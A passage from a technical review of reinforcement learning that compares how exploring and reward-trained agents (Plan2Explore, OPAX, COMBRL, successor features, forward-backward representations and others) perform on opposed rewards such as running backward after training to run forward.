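In all three main papers, agents that explored without a task reward did better on the opposed tasks than agents trained on the primary reward. The agreement gives this result some support because the experiments use different inputs, models and planners, although OPAX and COMBRL come from the same group at ETH Zürich. The papers show the opposed scores only in charts, so the ranking of the agents is clear but the size of the gaps is not.

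| | Plan2Explore | OPAX | COMBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies in the opposed tests | Cheetah | Pendulum, Swimmer, Cheetah | MountainCar, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Pendulum (two pairs), Reacher, Pusher |
| Suite | Control Suite | Gym for Pendulum, Control Suite for the others | Gym |
| Agents trained on the primary reward | Dreamer | H-UCRL | A greedy planner, PETS, COMBRL with a finite λ |
| Agents with no task reward | Plan2Explore, random exploration | OPAX, two simpler explorers, random exploration | COMBRL with an infinite λ |
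| Planner for the opposed task | A new policy trained in the world model | iCEM | SAC |
| Training runs per agent | 3 | 10 | Not stated |

### A cheetah that practised only forward running

Sekar and colleagues collected data with a Dreamer agent rewarded only for running forward. They then trained three new policies inside its world model, rewarding one for running backward, one for flipping forward and one for flipping backward. They repeated the procedure with Plan2Explore and with an agent that explored with random actions, using world models of the same size.

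Dreamer did well on forward running, but on each of the three new tasks it did only about as well as random exploration and worse than Plan2Explore. Sekar and colleagues conclude that Dreamer had not learned a global model of its world.

Random exploration is a very low standard for this body. For running forward, Sekar and colleagues do print the scores after 3.5 million steps:

| Agent | What guided its exploration | Score on running forward |
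|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | The forward reward | 889 |
| Plan2Explore | Ensemble disagreement, planned many steps ahead | 784 |
| Curiosity | The world model's own error | 496 |
| Retrospective Disagreement | Ensemble disagreement, planned one step ahead | 9 |
| Random exploration | Nothing | 0.8 |
| MAX | Information gain, in an earlier method adapted to images | 0.8 |

A score of 1,000 requires running at 10 metres per second throughout, so Plan2Explore's cheetah averaged about 8 metres per second and the random explorer's less than 1 centimetre per second. In another experiment, the random explorer moved randomly for a million steps, then had 150 episodes with the forward reward, and scored only 19. The cheetah's body is not symmetrical, so these figures don't carry over exactly to running backward. Still, a model that is no more useful than one trained on random movement probably gives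 the planner very little useful information.

Dreamer did as badly on both flipping tasks as on running backward, even though flipping is not the opposite of running forward. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that an opposed reward is harder for a forward-trained agent than any other new reward. It can't rule this out either, because if all three scores are close to the minimum, any extra difficulty in the opposed task could barely lower its score.

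Dreamer's dynamics may not be the only problem, since the forward training could also have harmed its reward predictor and latent state. Sekar and colleagues do not test these parts separately.

The cheetah also suits Plan2Explore. Over the 20 Control Suite tasks that Sekar and colleagues tried, Plan2Explore averaged 564, against 342 for random exploration and 695 for Dreamer trained on each task. On a scale where random exploration is 0 and the task-trained Dreamer is 1, Plan2Explore's average is 0.63. It reaches 0.88 on running forward with the cheetah but only 0.07 on making a four-legged body walk. Random exploration did better than Plan2Explore on four of the 20 tasks, including all three that involve spinning or turning an object with a finger. An opposed test on the four-legged body might well have produced two failures instead of a failure and a success.

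### Three tasks that H-UCRL had not seen

Sukhija and colleagues compared OPAX with H-UCRL, an earlier algorithm that learns one task at a time. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Plan2Explore and Dreamer because OPAX borrows its optimistic planner from H-UCRL and both agents learn models that predict the state. The main difference is that, while collecting data, OPAX plans to maximise information and H-UCRL plans to maximise the primary reward.

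That difference matters even though H-UCRL does explore. Suppose its model can't predict whether a push will slow the cheetah down or speed it up. H-UCRL plans as if the push will speed it up, because that would earn the most forward reward. If the cheetah slows down instead, H-UCRL stops using the push. OPAX's objective doesn't depend on the direction of the change, so OPAX keeps trying the push until its model can predict the result.

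Three of the test tasks were new to H-UCRL:

| H-UCRL's training task | New task |
|---|---|
| Pendulum, keep down | Pendulum, swing up |
| Swimmer, go to the target | Swimmer, go away from the target |
| Cheetah, run forward | Cheetah, run backward |

The pendulum row could be confusing because Sukhija and colleagues also trained H-UCRL to swing the pendulum up, in a run that used a Gaussian process as the dynamics model. In the runs with neural ensembles, H-UCRL trained only on keeping the pendulum down, so swinging up was a new task. The text and the chart's titles are consistent on this, but the chart's caption gives the wrong number for the Gaussian process panel.

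OPAX and the two simpler explorers outperformed H-UCRL on all three new tasks, "by a large margin" according to Sukhija and colleagues. Training on one reward therefore hurt H-UCRL's performance considerably on the opposed tasks. OPAX also matched H-UCRL on the six tasks for which H-UCRL had trained, so exploring without a reward did not visibly hurt OPAX's performance there.

The pendulum result is the most informative of the three, because keeping the rod down gives an agent so little experience of the upper half of the circle. When H-UCRL trained on swinging up with a Gaussian process, it did as well as OPAX, so it could learn the task. The two runs used different types of model, but the obvious explanation is still that keeping the rod down gave H-UCRL the wrong data for swinging up.

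For the swimmer and the cheetah, the opposed reward is the exact negation of the primary reward. The swimmer's primary reward is minus its distance from the target, and its opposed reward is that distance. Neither agent's reward includes an effort term, so negating it gives the semantic opposite without rewarding wasted torque.

The swimmer's raw returns are easy to misread. The axis is marked from −300 to −100 on the chart for going to the target and from 300 to 500 on the chart for going away. A swimmer that stays near its starting point earns the same amount on both tasks, with the sign reversed. Judging by the two axes, this amount may be around 300, so a return of 400 for going away would be only about 100 better than staying near the start.

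H-UCRL had trouble here even though swimming away from a target uses much the same strokes as swimming towards it. One possible reason is that an agent that has learned to reach the target spends most of its time near it, so its neural network may predict poorly at distances missing from the training data. Water behaves the same way everywhere, but this fact isn't built into a network that takes position as an input. Sukhija and colleagues do not examine the swimmer separately, so this explanation is a guess.

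The researchers believe that a task-specific agent explores only the states and actions relevant to its task, which would explain the results on all three tasks. This is very plausible, but they didn't check it directly. They measured the ensemble's uncertainty over the pendulum's reachable states and found that it fell more slowly with random exploration than with OPAX or the simpler explorers, but they didn't include H-UCRL in that measurement. The most direct evidence would be how accurately the task-trained agent's model predicts the movements that the opposed task needs, and none of the three papers reports this.

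The two simpler explorers also seek out uncertainty, but they plan with the model's average prediction or with samples from the ensemble instead of OPAX's optimistic outcomes. They too did well on the new tasks. This suggests that exploring matters much more for performance on an opposed reward than OPAX's optimism does.

### Seven pairs of Gym tasks

Iten and colleagues, who presented COMBRL at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, ran the broadest test, comparing four agents on seven pairs of tasks. The greedy planner maximises the primary reward predicted by the average model. PETS also maximises the primary reward, but predicts it from trajectories sampled from the ensemble. The other two are balanced COMBRL, with a tuned λ, and reward-free COMBRL, with an infinite λ. After all four had explored for several episodes, Iten and colleagues began periodically testing the agents' models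 on the opposed task.

The reward-free agent had the highest opposed return on all seven pairs. On the primary tasks, COMBRL with a tuned λ generally did best, particularly where rewards were sparse.

The reward-free agent would be unlikely to win seven out of seven by luck. If all four agents were equally good and the results independent, its probability of coming first every time would be (1/4)⁷, or 1 in 16,384. If it were only as good as its strongest rival, and the other two agents had no chance of winning, the probability would be (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. Any bias from tuning λ would have helped the balanced agent instead.

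The ranking doesn't show whether the winner performed the opposed task well. On Hopper, Reacher and Pusher, standing still may already earn a good score, so the winner could have come first without doing so. Without these three pairs, the reward-free agent still wins four out of four, which has a probability of 1 in 256 by the first calculation.

The most demanding of the remaining four pairs are running backward after running forward, and swinging up after keeping down. All three papers found that explorers were better at running backward, and OPAX and COMBRL found the same for swinging up.

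Iten and colleagues describe opposed rewards for Gym or DeepMind Control environments, but every pair they list is from Gym. The evidence from the Control Suite therefore comes from three tests, Plan2Explore's on the cheetah and OPAX's on the cheetah and the swimmer.

A further measurement helps explain why the reward-free agent wins. After each episode on Pendulum, Iten and colleagues drew 100 random state-action pairs and recorded the model's uncertainty at those points. With no task reward, the uncertainty fell across these random points and not only along the paths the agent had taken. Low uncertainty does not guarantee low error, but one would expect this pattern from a model usable for many rewards.

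### How much exploration is enough

An agent can also be trained to fall between greedily pursuing the reward and ignoring it. Iten and colleagues trained COMBRL with various values of λ on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Reacher and Pusher, and recorded the final return on both the primary and the opposed task. The paper again reports these returns only in a chart.

As λ rose from zero, the opposed return improved while the primary return stayed high, but the primary return could fall at large values of λ. Iten and colleagues conclude that some intermediate value of λ gives the agent most of the improvement in opposed return while preserving most of the primary return.

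It makes sense that a little exploration barely lowers the agent's return on its primary task. A greedy agent soon collects many near-identical strides, and one more forward gallop adds little to what its model already covers. Replacing some of these strides with unfamiliar movements may even help if the model was wrong about a useful action. Once exploration takes up most of the episodes, the agent has less data on the states that a fast forward runner passes through, and its primary return falls.

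No single value of λ works well everywhere, because the right value depends on the scales of the reward and the state. Someone with a new robot would have to find a good range by trial and error, and would need an opposed task, or at least a second task, to measure what the model had gained.

The results differ on how much an agent loses by ignoring the reward completely. OPAX matched H-UCRL on H-UCRL's own tasks, whereas Plan2Explore scored 12 per cent less than Dreamer on running forward, and COMBRL's primary return could drop at large λ. OPAX's scores are the best from any episode, which could hide a slower start. Several of its tasks are also small enough for an explorer to cover most of what matters. MountainCar has only two state variables, position and velocity, and one throttle, so an agent can hardly avoid learning what it needs. The cheetah has many more ways to move, and most of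 them are useless for running in either direction.

### Reward-free agents have no aim to reverse

A serious objection to treating these results as tests of reversal is that Plan2Explore, OPAX and reward-free COMBRL never had a primary reward, so running backward is a new task for them like any other. Only Dreamer, H-UCRL, PETS, the greedy planner and balanced COMBRL were tested on the opposite of their training reward. The comparison therefore measures how much an agent's performance suffers when a single reward determines what data it collects. It does not show that a reward-free agent can train for one goal and then switch to its opposite.

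For OPAX and COMBRL, this objection is almost literally true. Their dynamics models predict the state, and the reward plays no part in training them. If H-UCRL's model had trained on the data OPAX collected, it would have been the same as OPAX's model apart from the random starting weights, so any difference in the opposed scores must come from the data or from chance.

The objection limits what can be concluded from the explorers' success, but not from the task-trained agents' failures. H-UCRL had a primary reward, and the model it learned was a poor basis for the opposed one. An agent can learn to run forward very well without learning enough about how its legs move to run backward.

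Broad coverage explains the explorers' success better than the absence of a task reward does. Random exploration and MAX also had no task reward, and their cheetahs scored below 1 out of 1,000 even on running forward. Retrospective Disagreement used the same measure of novelty as Plan2Explore, but it could look only one step beyond the data it already had, and it scored 9. These agents found fewer useful movements than Plan2Explore did.

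Balanced COMBRL gives the best answer to the objection because it has an aim that can be reversed. The experiments with different values of λ show that the agent can keep a high forward return and also get better at running backward. In the seven-pair comparison, HalfCheetah is especially interesting because λ was annealed, so the agent explored early on but chose actions almost purely for forward speed by the last episodes. Without the numbers, it's hard to say how well it ran backward. The reward-free agent did better, so the early exploration did not make up the whole difference.

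Even the results for balanced COMBRL don't show whether an opposed reward is harder than an equally unfamiliar reward that doesn't oppose the training reward. Answering that would require testing the same task-trained agent on both kinds. Iten and colleagues used only opposed tasks, and all three tasks that were new to H-UCRL reversed its training task. The cheetah's flips are the only such comparison in the three papers, and scores on both kinds of task were close to those of random exploration.

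### A robot that could walk backward

Learning from one reward sometimes prepares an agent well enough for the opposite one. In *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019) trained a dynamics model only on forward walking, and it was good enough for walking backward.

Their robot was Minitaur, a machine with four legs and a body about 40 centimetres long. It learned to walk from 36 episodes of 7.5 seconds each, or 4.5 minutes of data. The reward was:

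r = −|v − v*| − 0.001 |yaw| − 0.01 (roll² + pitch²)

Here v is the forward speed and v* is the desired speed, which rose from 0 to 0.66 metres per second over the first three seconds of each episode and then stayed there. The other terms penalised tilting and turning away from straight ahead. A planner based on the cross-entropy method chose the actions, and Yang and colleagues retrained the model on all the data after every three episodes.

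They then kept the model and changed the reward. When they set v* to a backward speed, the planner made the robot walk backward. When they replaced the yaw penalty with a desired turning rate, it made the robot turn left or right at 15 degrees per second while walking forward. Neither task required new data.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two results could be closer than "success" and "failure" suggest. Yang and colleagues include a chart of how the robot's speed followed the desired backward speed, but they don't compare the robot with a specialist or an exploring agent. An exploring agent's model might have done much better. H-UCRL may have moved the cheetah backward to some degree and still finished far behind OPAX.

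Even so, forward walking evidently taught the model something about walking backward, and Yang and colleagues don't test why. Frequent replanning may have helped. Their planner started again from the robot's latest state every 72 milliseconds, which stops errors from building up, and it planned only 450 milliseconds ahead, during which the robot covers about 30 centimetres at top speed. Minitaur's model also had direct access to the speed, so it needed no reward predictor. But neither feature can be sufficient, because H-UCRL also replanned constantly over a short horizon and had direct access to the speed, and it still did badly on running backward.

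The way Yang and colleagues trained the model may have helped more. Most dynamics models learn to predict one step from a true state, but theirs learned to predict 20 steps in a row, or 120 milliseconds, with each prediction starting from the previous one. In simulation, a model trained on single steps could not follow the robot's movement over a long period, and the planner didn't achieve a high reward with it. However, they made this comparison on forward walking, so it doesn't show that the longer predictions made walking backward possible.

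A more convincing explanation is that the robot never had to discover how to step. Yang and colleagues built in a trajectory generator for each leg, which extends and shortens the leg in a regular rhythm. Without corrections, the generators make the robot step in place. The planner adds corrections, adjusts the rhythm and controls the forward and backward swing of the legs. To walk forward, it swings each leg forward while the foot is up and backward while the foot is on the ground, and to walk backward, it has to swap the two. This is a much smaller change than the cheetah has to make, because the cheetah must find an entire backward gait from torques at six joints.

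The Minitaur agent also learned more than forward speed from its primary reward. The cheetah's reward increases with speed up to its limit, so slowing down is almost never useful. Minitaur's reward penalises going too fast as much as going too slowly, so the planner has to brake as well as accelerate. At low speed, braking a little too hard moves the robot backward.

Minitaur also spent a fair amount of time at low speed. The desired speed was below 0.1 metres per second for about the first 0.45 seconds of each episode, or around 16 seconds over 36 episodes. This is 2,700 of the 45,000 control steps. The robot also moved more slowly than intended early in training, when the model was still inaccurate.

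Yang and colleagues' small dataset may have been an advantage. They began with random trajectories and kept them for later training. If only the first three episodes were random, they still made up 8 per cent of the final data. Plan2Explore's comparison ran for 3.5 million steps, or 3,500 episodes, so three random episodes would make up less than 0.1 per cent. Minitaur's training ended before forward walking could dominate its data. Random movements added to a stepping rhythm are also more informative than random torques on a cheetah.

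Other experiments support the idea that the content of the primary task matters more than its direction. Lutter and colleagues' walker models transferred better from running to standing than from standing to running, because running already includes upright postures. Similarly, Minitaur's forward task included standing still, braking and stepping.

Reward-driven data were also good enough in the four-room building of Tamassia and colleagues, at least for the variant that predicted coordinates. An agent has to wander through much of a building before it first finds the goal, so it learns the layout while searching, but a cheetah can keep improving at running forward without ever discovering a backward gait.

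Yang and colleagues trained models in simulation both with and without the trajectory generators, and the planner reached a similar forward reward with each. Comparing these models on walking backward could test the explanation for Minitaur. If the built-in stepping made the difference, only the model trained with the generators should support walking backward.

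## Agents that take the reward as an input

When Plan2Explore, OPAX and COMBRL are given a new reward, a planner still has to search the model for good behaviour. Other agents do that work during training. They learn values or policies for many rewards at once and take a description of the reward as an input, usually a list of numbers called a task vector. When the experimenter supplies the vector for running backward, such an agent can act almost immediately. It therefore also meets the stricter definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning used by researchers who exclude planning.

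Multiplying a task vector by −1 reverses it, but whether the agent has learned anything useful for the reversed vector depends on the task vectors and experience it trained on.

### Successor features and stored policies

Successor features apply to rewards that are weighted sums of known quantities:

r = φ · w

Here φ is a list of features of each step, such as the cheetah's forward speed and its squared torque, and the task vector w gives the weight of each feature. For every policy π that the agent stores, it learns the expected discounted sum of each feature:

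ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ at step 0 + γ × (φ at step 1) + γ² × (φ at step 2) + …]

The value of that policy under any task vector w is then ψ^π(s, a) · w. Replacing w with −w exactly negates every stored policy's value, without new experience. For a semantic opposite, the experimenter flips the sign of only the weight on speed.

This calculation only evaluates stored policies. To produce a new one, the agent uses generalised policy improvement (GPI). At each state, it calculates the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the successor features are exact, then from any state, the new policy does at least as well as any stored policy.

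When the reward is negated, GPI values each action at minus the lowest value that any stored policy gives it on the primary reward, whereas the true optimum depends on the lowest value over all policies. GPI therefore needs stored policies that do badly on the primary reward, but training an agent to do well on that reward provides little reason to keep them.

In the two-move task from earlier, with one feature for each ending (up, down and right), the task vector is (10, −10, 1) and its reverse is (−10, 10, −1). If the agent stores a single policy that goes down with probability p after going left, the value of going left under that policy and the reversed reward is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10.

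| Stored policy's move after going left | Reversed value of left | Reversed value of right | GPI's first move | Reversed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | −10 | −1 | Right | −1 |
| Down 40 per cent of the time | −2 | −1 | Right | −1 |
| Down half the time | 0 | −1 | Left | +10 |
| Always down | +10 | −1 | Left | +10 |

The third row is the random policy from the earlier example, which GPI improves on. GPI goes left only if the stored policy goes down more than 45 per cent of the time. If the agent stores several deterministic policies, at least one must go down after left, the move that earns −10 on the primary task. The best primary policy never makes that move, so storing it alone leads to the same failure as picking the action with the lowest Q*.

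Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, give a bound on how far GPI can fall short of the best possible value. For exact successor features it is:

shortfall ≤ 2 φ_max ‖w′ − z‖ / (1 − γ)

Here w′ is the new task vector, z is the nearest vector whose best policy the agent has stored, and φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector. The values of any two policies on the new task can differ by at most 2 φ_max ‖w′‖ / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if w′ is closer to z than to zero. If the agent has stored only the policy for w, and the new task is −w, the distance is twice the length of w, and the bound is twice the largest possible shortfall. Also storing the policy for a vector of the same length at right angles to −w would still leave the bound uninformative, since the distance would be about 1.4 times that length.

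### Avoiding what the agent learned to collect

GPI can do much better than this bound guarantees. Borsa and colleagues built an agent that uses one neural network to estimate the successor features of many policies. The network takes a policy's task vector z as an input, so the agent can predict how the policy for z would perform on a different task w′.

Borsa and colleagues trained the agent in a simulated 3D room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons, which it saw in first person. Each feature recorded whether the agent had just collected one type of object. Each of the four training tasks gave a reward of 1 for collecting one type and nothing for the others. At intervals during training, they froze the network and tested it on new task vectors, running 20 one-minute episodes for each. Some vectors had negative weights, such as 1 for the first type and −1 for the second. The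 agent had never received a negative reward in training.

It generalised well to these tasks, and considerably better than ordinary value networks that take the task vector as an input. The paper gives the scores only in charts, but it describes how the results depended on the policies that GPI considered:

- GPI over the four training policies gave good results, including on tasks with negative weights.
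- Using only the policy for the new task vector was clearly worse.
- Adding the new vector's policy to the four training policies sometimes lowered the score, especially on tasks with negative weights.

The last result is surprising, since GPI had more policies to choose from. Borsa and colleagues think errors in the successor features are a very likely cause. The network had trained on vectors scattered closely around the four training tasks, so its estimates for a negative vector were probably poor. GPI takes the highest estimate, which may be high only because it is wrong. When Borsa and colleagues scattered the training vectors more widely, the policy for the new vector almost matched GPI over the training policies.

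Negative weights may have been easier here than running backward would be for a cheetah, for at least two reasons. First, the stored policies already included some of the required behaviour. An agent that has learned to collect hats walks past most televisions, so its hat policy is a reasonable starting point for a task that penalises televisions.

Second, GPI can avoid a penalty by repeatedly putting it off. Borsa and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions: waiting earns nothing, and taking earns w and ends the task. They point out that GPI solves this task for every w if the agent has trained on one positive and one negative value. With discounting, one positive value is enough. The policy learned from that value always chooses to take immediately. If the new w is −1 and γ is 0.9, taking now is worth −1, while waiting once and then taking is worth −0.9. The agent therefore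 waits, faces the same choice again, and keeps waiting forever, which is the best it can do. Similarly, a policy for collecting televisions could help an agent avoid them, because the agent can always pick the action that delays the next television the longest.

Given only a forward runner's successor features, GPI would favour whichever torque slows the next few strides, so the cheetah would probably brake or stumble rather than run backward. Those features don't predict what a coordinated series of backward strides would achieve. The tasks with only negative weights are also weak tests because an agent that touches nothing earns zero, the highest possible score. Tasks that mix positive and negative weights are more demanding.

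In another run, Borsa and colleagues added four training tasks with negative weights. One of them was the exact negation of an original task, with a weight of −1 on the first type of object. Adding such tasks is a sensible way to build a more flexible agent, but that pair can no longer serve as a zero-shot test of opposed rewards.

*Robust Successor Features* (2026), by Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, extends successor features to changes in dynamics. In a grid world with unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics, their method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for a baseline based on Borsa and colleagues' work. When the dynamics stay the same, as in an opposed-reward test, their guarantee reduces to the older one, so it has the same weakness for reversed task vectors.

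### Opposite points on a sphere

Successor features need someone to choose the features. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn them from stored experience without any reward. The method starts from the successor measure M^π(s′ | s, a), which is the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s and then following π. The value of any reward is the sum of these visits multiplied by the reward at each state:

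Q^π(s, a) = Σ M^π(s′ | s, a) r(s′)

The agent approximates the successor measure with two neural networks:

M^π_z(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

The forward network F takes the current state, the action and the vector z of a policy π_z. The backward network B takes only the future state, and ρ(s′) is the frequency of that state in the dataset. Substituting this into the value gives:

Q^π_z(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z) · E[r B]

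The reward appears only in the task vector z_r = E[r B], the average product of the reward and B over the dataset. During training, each policy π_z learns to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. To pursue a new reward, the agent calculates z_r and runs the matching policy.

Under exact negation, the task vector changes sign:

z₋ᵣ = E[−r B] = −E[r B] = −z_r

Unlike an agent with a plain value function, this agent has learned a separate prediction for the opposite policy. F(s, a, −z_r) predicts where the agent will go if it pursues the negated reward from then on. In the two-move task, F(start, left, z_r) predicts that the agent will finish at up, and F(start, left, −z_r) predicts that it will finish at down. Each prediction gives the correct value of 10 for left on the corresponding task. If the agent kept F(s, a, z_r) and reversed only the second factor, it would just be flipping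 the sign of its old Q-function.

*TD-JEPA* presents a related method in which the agent fits the reward by linear regression on its learned features. The regression weights are the task vector, so negating the reward negates the vector too.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes the length of its task vector but not the best policy, so the agent can give all its vectors the same length. They then lie on a sphere, and exact negation moves a task to the opposite point. *TD-JEPA* draws half of its training vectors at random from this sphere. Each vector is as likely as its opposite, so these draws favour neither forward nor backward running. The other half are the features of states in the dataset, which roughly correspond to tasks of reaching those states. The opposite tasks, keeping away from those states, come up only among the random draws, so the training is not perfectly balanced.

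The sphere also has many dimensions. In *TD-JEPA* it has 50, and only about one random direction in 10,000 lies within 60 degrees of any given direction. The agent will almost never have trained on a vector very close to the one for running backward, so its networks have to generalise from vectors that are mostly at nearly right angles to it.

Training on opposite vectors doesn't add data on the opposite behaviour. If the dataset contains almost nothing except forward running, the policy for −z_r has to choose among actions whose results aren't in the data, and it will tend to choose those whose value F overestimates. *TD-JEPA* addresses a similar problem with datasets of expert-like behaviour by adding a penalty that keeps the policy close to the actions in the data. With a forward runner's data, such a penalty would pull the backward policy towards running forward.

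The number of features matters too. If the 50 features describe the cheetah's posture but hardly vary with its speed, the rewards for running forward and backward both have task vectors close to zero. Negating the reward exactly doesn't make this worse, because the fitted version of −r is minus the fitted version of r. *TD-JEPA* also bounds the error in predicted values, and the bound is the same for r and −r. However, the bound is an average over policies, so the error could still be large for the one policy that runs backward.

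Rewards for opposite behaviours usually do not have opposite task vectors. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of states with speeds of −5, 0 and 5 metres per second, and B has a separate feature for each speed. The clamped forward reward of Sekar and colleagues gives a task vector in which only the third feature is nonzero, and their backward reward gives one in which only the first is. These vectors are at right angles, but they would be opposite if speed itself were the only feature. An agent's score on the exact negation of the forward reward is therefore not a reliable guide to its score on a clamped backward reward.

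### What a constant does to the task vector

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every action in a task that never ends, so the best policy stays the same. The task vector still changes:

z_(r+c) = z_r + c E[B]

With a perfect representation, F(s, a, z) · E[B] is the total discounted number of future visits, which is 1/(1 − γ) for every action, so the extra term does not affect the choice of action. The term can differ between actions if the representation is imperfect. A large constant also turns the vector towards E[B], so little of the original reward's direction remains after rescaling.

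*TD-JEPA* reports that adding 1 to every reward before calculating the task vector significantly improved zero-shot performance on OGBench, a collection of goal-reaching navigation and manipulation tasks.

A likely explanation involves how common the goal is in the data. Suppose the reward is 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, and one state in a thousand is at the goal. Let G be the average of B over the goal states and N its average over all the others:

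| Reward elsewhere | Reward at the goal | How it arises | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | Original reward | −0.999 N |
| 0 | 1 | Original reward plus 1 | 0.001 G |
| 0 | −1 | Add 1, then negate | −0.001 G |
| 1 | 0 | Negate without adding 1 | 0.999 N |

Before the shift, the vector points away from the average of nearly everything in the dataset. After the shift and rescaling, it points towards the goal, much like the state-based vectors that are used for half of the training. The regression in *TD-JEPA* multiplies all these vectors by the same matrix, so the argument still applies.

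The rewards in the last two rows both favor staying away from the goal, and they have the same best policies if the episode doesn't end early. But their task vectors are quite different, so an imperfect agent could pass one version of the test and fail the other. Anyone who runs an opposed-reward test on this kind of agent should choose the constant in advance and report it. The complement, 1 − r, has the same problem, because its vector is −z_r + E[B] instead of the antipodal point.

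### Scores on the cheetah benchmark

The usual zero-shot benchmark on the DeepMind Control Suite asks the cheetah to walk and to run, both forward and backward. The agents learn from ExoRL, a public collection of data from agents that explored without a task reward. *TD-JEPA* compares eight methods on this data. All of them learn successor features for many policies and differ mainly in how they learn the features that describe a reward. The scores are averages over the cheetah tasks, with a maximum of 1,000:

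| Method | How it learns features | Score from joint readings | Score from camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TD-JEPA* | Predicts the features of states that its own policies will visit | 689 | 706 |
| Forward-backward | Approximates the successor measure with F and B | 673 | 622 |
| BYOL-γ | Predicts the features of later states in the data | 647 | 680 |
| BYOL | Predicts the features of the next state | 623 | 468 |
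| HILP | Matches distances between features to travel times | 618 | 333 |
| Laplacian | Gives successive states similar features | 615 | 242 |
| ICVF | Learns values for many possible intentions | 606 | 395 |
| RLDP | Predicts its own features over several steps | 576 | 605 |

The averages combine the two directions, but an agent that was perfect at moving forward and scored zero moving backward would average 500, so a higher average requires some success in both. With two tasks in each direction, TD-JEPA's average of 689 means it scored at least 377 in its weaker direction, and its average of 706 from images means at least 412. Forward-backward representations must have scored at least 345 in their weaker direction from joint readings. These agents can therefore move the cheetah both ways to a meaningful extent. The Laplacian method's 242 from images could come entirely from one direction.

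The gap between the top two methods is small when they use joint readings. The standard errors are about 7 and 5 points, so a difference of 16 points could partly be luck. The researchers also tried six configurations of each method and reported the best one for each domain, which makes all the scores somewhat too favourable.

Like the model-based explorers, these agents had no primary reward to reverse. Training the same methods on data from a forward runner would test reversal more strictly and show how much of their success depends on ExoRL's coverage.

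### Rewards inside and outside the trained range

*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) describes an agent that collects all its experience while pursuing a primary reward. During training, it relabels half of each batch of stored steps with other rewards, and its policy and value function receive a description of the reward to pursue. The agent can thus learn several behaviours from the same experience.

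In the basic version, Nauman and colleagues create the other rewards by multiplying each coefficient of the primary reward by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. For HalfCheetah, the agent learns about rewards that weight forward speed and effort between a quarter and four times as much as the primary reward does. They chose only positive factors to preserve the qualitative structure of the reward. Rewarding backward running requires a factor of −1 on the speed term, which is outside the trained range.

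In some versions, the experimenter can't enter a factor of −1. The agents built on the algorithms SimbaV2 and BRC look up each reward in a finite table of learned descriptions, which has no entry for a reward the agent never trained on. The image-based agent, built on DrQ-v2, takes the factors themselves as inputs, so the experimenter could enter −1, but the agent's networks would have to extrapolate well beyond their training data.

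Some Control Suite rewards are products of terms, and there the factors change the terms' exponents instead of their weights. An exponent of −1 turns a term c into 1/c, so a term of 0.01 becomes 100. Since this does not negate the reward, the experimenter would have to write the opposite as a separate formula.

The agent can also train on separate reward formulas. In their zero-shot tests, Nauman and colleagues relabelled the cheetah's data with rewards for running at particular speeds, from 0 to 12 metres per second. The agent still collected data only by running forward as fast as it could. After a million steps, they changed the target speed and left the networks unchanged. The cheetah adjusted its speed about as well as an agent that had practised under all of these rewards.

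None of the targets was negative. The data from a cheetah that runs at 11 metres per second include slow forward running, because it ran slowly early in training and passes through lower speeds whenever it accelerates from rest. Speeding up doesn't give it experience of running backward.

Adding a target of −5 metres per second would bring the reward inside the trained range but would not solve the lack of data. Nauman and colleagues name this as a key limitation, because behaviour that is rare in the primary task's data may be hard to learn without more exploration. In their experiments with a simulated humanoid on eight tasks, the agent reached up to 40 per cent of optimal performance on the second task with no further training for the best pairs of tasks, while other pairs transferred less well.

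This agent could also help separate two causes of failure. If an experimenter adds the backward reward to the relabelled set, the agent is trained on that reward but has only forward experience. The reward description is then no longer new, so a failure would point to the data or to the difficulty of learning from it. This would be a useful control, though it would not test transfer to an unseen reward.

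*Operator Deep Q-Learning* (Tang, Feng and Liu, 2022) gives the agent the reward's values at a set of reference points, rather than its coefficients. These points can come from the stored data. The network learns the operator G*, which maps a reward function to its optimal Q-function. Each update uses a random reward function drawn from a distribution that the experimenter specifies. Reversing the reward's sign stays within the trained range if this distribution produces r and −r equally often, but not if it produces only positive rewards for reaching goals.

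Tang and colleagues list several properties of the operator to guide the design of the network. One of them is that multiplying the reward by any real number α multiplies the optimal values by α:

G*[αr] = α G*[r]

This is true when α is zero or positive but false when α is negative. In the two-move task, the rule would give going left a value of −10 instead of 10 under the negated reward, which is the same mistake as picking the action with the lowest Q*.

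Fortunately, the network does not have to follow the false part of the rule. It calculates K weighted averages of the reward values and takes the largest:

G[r](s, a) = (1/(1 − γ)) × max over k of Σⱼ wₖ(ξⱼ | s, a) r(ξⱼ)

Here ξⱼ is a reference point and wₖ is its weight in the k-th average. Each average in effect describes one possible future. With a single average, negating the reward would only change the sign of the output. With two, one average can put its weight on up and the other on down, so the maximum gives left a value of 10 whether or not the reward is negated. This resembles GPI, except that the agent learns all K futures together instead of taking them from stored policies. If the reference points include no state near down, no choice of weights can represent that future.

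In one version of the design, the weights are positive and sum to 1, so adding a constant c to the reward raises every action's value by exactly c/(1 − γ). This leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, even if the network is inaccurate. Forward-backward representations don't have this guarantee built in.

### Policies that watch the reward arrive

A policy can also take the reward as an input by observing the number it receives at each step. *Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) trained policies whose only input was the history of their own actions and rewards. These policies had no description of the reward function and could not observe the state, so they had to infer what was happening from how the reward changed as they acted.

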